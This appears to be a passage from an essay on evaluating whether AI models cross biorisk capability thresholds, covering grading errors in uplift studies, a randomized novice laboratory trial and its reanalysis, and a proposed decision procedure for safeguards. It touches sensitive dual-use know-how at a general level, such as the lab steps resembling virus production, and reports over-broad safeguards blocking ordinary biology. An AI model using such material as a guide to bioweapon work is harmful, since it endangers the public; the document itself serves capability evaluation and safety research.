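Wrongly concluding that a model has crossed a capability threshold mainly harms legitimate researchers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched the model, so that it could release it for other uses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that by August the company had cut these blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.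 The size of the cut suggests how much ordinary biology a broad safeguard can block.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* argues that the way thresholds are written favors concluding that a model has not crossed them. No developer can ethically test whether a model helps someone make a real weapon from start to finish, so the evidence that a model has crossed a threshold is always incomplete. A developer can conclude that it has not by citing just one missing or uncertain step. The essay proposes earlier warning levels based on what developers can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial or how much human correction the model needs.

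This seems right about the burden of proof. Anthropic added protections for Mythos 5 even though it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. The essay objects that no prior commitment required this, so a developer under more commercial pressure could have decided otherwise.

### Is a pass false if the product works?

If an agent uses a wrong method but happens to produce a design that works, an evaluator of scientific skill would call this a false pass. Someone responsible for security might object that the harm comes from the product, whatever the agent understood, and that subtracting such passes makes a dangerous model look safer. The wording of the thresholds supports this objection because it refers to what people could make and doesn't mention good scientific practice.

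A software test usually shows only that a file met certain criteria, not that the product works. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what each evaluation measured and which claims that supports. For example, a model that finds errors planted in a published protocol may still be unable to help someone whose experiment has failed. The security objection applies only when there is reason to believe the product would work outside the test.

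Even then, one working product may say little about the next. For a threshold decision, the evaluator should therefore ask only whether the method would hold up on comparable cases, not whether a specialist would accept it. Three kinds of success then need different treatment:

| Kind of success | Example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Only by the grader's criteria | A redesigned glowing protein that passes every file check but would not glow | As a failure, once there is good evidence that it would not work |
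| One-off | A wrong method that happens to produce one working design | By how often the method would work again |
| Repeatable | A program rebuilt from memory that works every time | As a full success, even if the agent cannot explain it |

A one-off success matters more if the user can recognize it. If a wrong method gives a working design 5 percent of the time, a person who tests 20 independent designs has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one that works. Testing is easy for a fluorescent protein, because a working design visibly glows. If tests are slow, expensive or dangerous, the user can try fewer designs, and the chance of success is much closer to 5 percent.

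This choice can change the corrected score. In the earlier audit of an agent that passed 17 percent of its runs, 24 of 50 passes were sound and the corrected score was 10 percent. If another 10 of the audited passes used a poor method that would keep working, counting them raises the corrected score to 13 percent. An evaluator should report both figures and use the higher one when deciding whether to rule a capability out.

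### How grading errors distort uplift

If the grader makes errors at the same rates for people with and without AI help, the measured uplift shrinks by the slope, just as differences between models do:

measured uplift = (1 − *a* − *b*) × true uplift

With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.20, a true uplift of 0.30 is measured as 0.21. Error rates that are the same in both groups therefore reduce the measured uplift but cannot create uplift where there is none.

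Error rates that differ between groups can produce a false uplift. Suppose AI help has no effect, and 20 percent of people in each group do sound work. At the usual error rates, 80 percent of sound work and 10 percent of unsound work passes, so the control group scores 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.10, or 0.24. If the false-pass rate in the AI group is 0.25, that group scores 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.25, or 0.36. The study then reports an uplift of 0.12 when the true figure is zero.

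This could easily happen, because a novice's own errors are often obvious, while a wrong answer written by a language model may have the right format and a plausible value. Hiding which group a submission came from does not solve the problem, since the submissions themselves differ.

False-fail rates can also differ between groups. If AI help raises true success from 0.20 to 0.50 but leads people to unfamiliar methods, the false-fail rate in the AI-assisted group might be 0.35. That group would then score 0.375, and the measured uplift would be 0.135 instead of 0.30. Auditing passes and failures separately in each group addresses both problems.

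Grading errors affect ratios differently from differences. Suppose AI help triples a rare success, from 2 to 6 percent. With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.20, the two groups score 11.4 and 14.2 percent, so the measured increase is only 1.25-fold. False passes are about equally common in both groups and outnumber the real successes. If *a* were zero, the measured ratio would be exactly three for any *b* that was the same in both groups. A study of rare successes therefore needs a grader that almost never accepts bad work.

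Software-only studies are the most exposed to these errors. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on existing biology benchmarks. Ten people without a science background did written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, and 47 people with a technical background and some Python did long coding and agentic tasks, typically one each. In such tests, a participant may be able to submit the AI's answer unchanged, so a faulty criterion that passes the model's wrong answers would also pass the participant's.

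### The Active Site laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), measured uplift in a real laboratory. Their organization, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for an eight-week study in the summer of 2025. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

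The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the laboratory work needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They practiced pipetting, grew cells, assembled DNA, produced a harmless virus and measured an RNA sample. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory. Staff assessed the results without knowing who had used AI.

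The main measure was whether a person completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

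These results do not show that AI help was useless, because too few people completed the central tasks to estimate its effect precisely. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

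Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned comparison because they chose it after seeing the results. The estimate does fit with their data on how far participants got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached the step in 21 of the 22 comparisons.

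Anthropic's threshold has no number, so whether a factor of 1.42 or 2.62 would count as "significantly" helping is a matter of judgment. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and did not require anyone to join the steps into one continuous process. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

Even a laboratory criterion can be too strict. Hong and colleagues lowered the required virus yield to a fifth of the original figure after the trial, but before learning which results came from which group. Participants had received too little DNA to reach the original yield, so competent work would have failed. The team set the new level by what its own staff could achieve.

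### What the transcripts added

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how the team read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The team focused on the DNA task, which begins with a purely computational step in which participants had to work out which of 17 supplied pieces of DNA would fit together, and by what method.

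In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most of them lacked the manual skill. But many had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method, which left only 29 with a plan that could have worked.

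The original coding thus graded an intermediate step leniently. It passed 23 of the 27 people who used the wrong pieces, a false-pass rate of 85 percent. With those people counted as ready for the bench, the success rate for the manual work was 12 of 56, or 21 percent. Among the 29 people with a workable plan, it was 41 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41 percent as an upper figure, because people who chose the wrong pieces might also have failed at the bench. The sample is also small, so 12 of 29 is compatible with a true rate of about 26 to 59 percent.

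Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the 2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice. That 31 of the 60 plans were unworkable is an indirect measure of how often they did so, since a participant may have ignored good advice or never asked for it. Hong and colleagues had also found that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. The AI group made its first requests sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right things.

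According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with poorly written prompts. If better advice had led 55 of the 60 people to a workable plan and 41 percent of them had still succeeded, about 23 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the DNA task instead of 12, a rise from 16 to 30 percent. The extra people with workable plans might be less skilled at the bench than the original 29, so only a new trial can show how much results would improve.

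### What a bench result can reveal

A laboratory outcome tests the product itself, so a faulty final product rarely passes. For example, sequencing shows whether the DNA is right, however convincing the plan looked. Bench work also shows whether a person can follow the advice, notice that something has gone wrong and recover. A software benchmark would not have revealed that participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. This may be because a video shows what the hands should do.

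However, the final outcome of a laboratory trial doesn't show why people succeeded or failed. The same 12 successes supported one conclusion about manual skill when the researchers looked only at requests for materials, and another when they read the notebooks. Laboratory results also go out of date quickly, because a trial takes months and models change in the meantime. It is probably most useful to run an occasional laboratory trial with full records, then use software tests to measure each new model on the computational steps where people failed. Those tests need a low false-fail rate, or they will miss improvements in the models.

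### A decision procedure

The corrected score has a range that accounts for sampling error and for runs on which specialists disagree. A developer can use it as follows.

1. Before testing, choose the skill that the test stands for, the kind of success that counts, and the action level, which is the success rate that would call for stronger safeguards. Publish the reasons.
2. Test a version of the model without safeguards, with good tools and a generous budget. Otherwise a low score may reflect refusals or a lack of time. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers had a variant without biological safeguards. They found mixed changes from earlier models rather than a distinct step up in biology.
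3. Calculate the corrected range from audited passes and audited failures. For the upper end, count disputed runs and repeatable successes by poor methods as real.
4. If the whole range is below the action level, rule out the skill for this model. If the whole range is above it, treat the skill as present.
5. If only the upper end crosses the action level, either apply the safeguards now or delay the release and gather more evidence. Releasing the model without safeguards while the question is open amounts to ruling the capability out.
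6. Look for what makes the range wide, and fix that first.
7. Repeat the test for each new model, and loosen the safeguards if better evidence brings the upper end below the action level.

For example, the agent that scored 52 percent in the earlier audit had a corrected range of 45 to 73 percent, including disputed runs. If the action level is 70 percent, the raw score is well below it, but the top of the range is above it. Much of the range's width came from 11 runs that the specialists could not settle. If clearer logs showed that six of these were sound and five were unsound, the range would narrow to 51 to 68 percent, and the developer could conclude that the agent was below the action level without running it again.

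OpenAI went through a similar sequence with a different risk. In 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that a new model had Critical cybersecurity capability. It then ran more evaluations, and in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

A high score on one skill, such as designing molecules, cannot establish a weapons capability if the user would be stuck at a later step. A low score on one step can rule the capability out only if the user has no way around that step, such as existing software or a skilled helper. Experts still have to judge separately whether harmless tasks are a fair substitute for dangerous ones, because the corrected range does not measure this.

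### Does this trigger safeguards too easily?

An upper limit can be high because a model is capable, but also because the test is small or the specialists disagree. A developer that followed this procedure with 20 runs per model would restrict almost everything. Researchers would then lose access to tools for medicine and vaccine design because an estimate was uncertain, and the delay could lead to deaths.

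How persuasive this is depends on how bad a missed capability is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is *k* times as bad, it is worth acting when the probability that the model has the capability exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). Using the upper end of a 95 percent range means acting when that probability is above roughly 2.5 percent, which makes sense if a miss is about 39 times as bad. Someone who thinks it is only 4 times as bad should act at 20 percent, and could use the upper end of a 60 percent range instead. A ratio of 39 does not seem extreme for weapons that could kill as many people as a pandemic, but it may be for a test that is only loosely connected to such weapons.

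Under this procedure, a developer can still try to rule out a crossing by doing more runs and audits, which narrow the range. The burden of a weak test therefore falls on the organization that can improve it. If developers had to act only when the lower end of the range crossed the threshold, they would benefit from testing too little.

That remedy may not keep working. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed a separate threshold, for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than the company would like. It responded by publishing reports on the risk of sabotage instead of relying on those assessments alone. If the biology threshold becomes as hard to rule out, more audits will not settle whether a model has crossed it, and developers will have to assume that it has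 and show that their safeguards are strong enough.

Safeguards also don't have to apply equally to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos instead of the more restricted Fable. This reduces the harm from a false alarm and so strengthens the case for acting early. Some harm remains, because applicants have to wait for approval and some legitimate ones may not get it.
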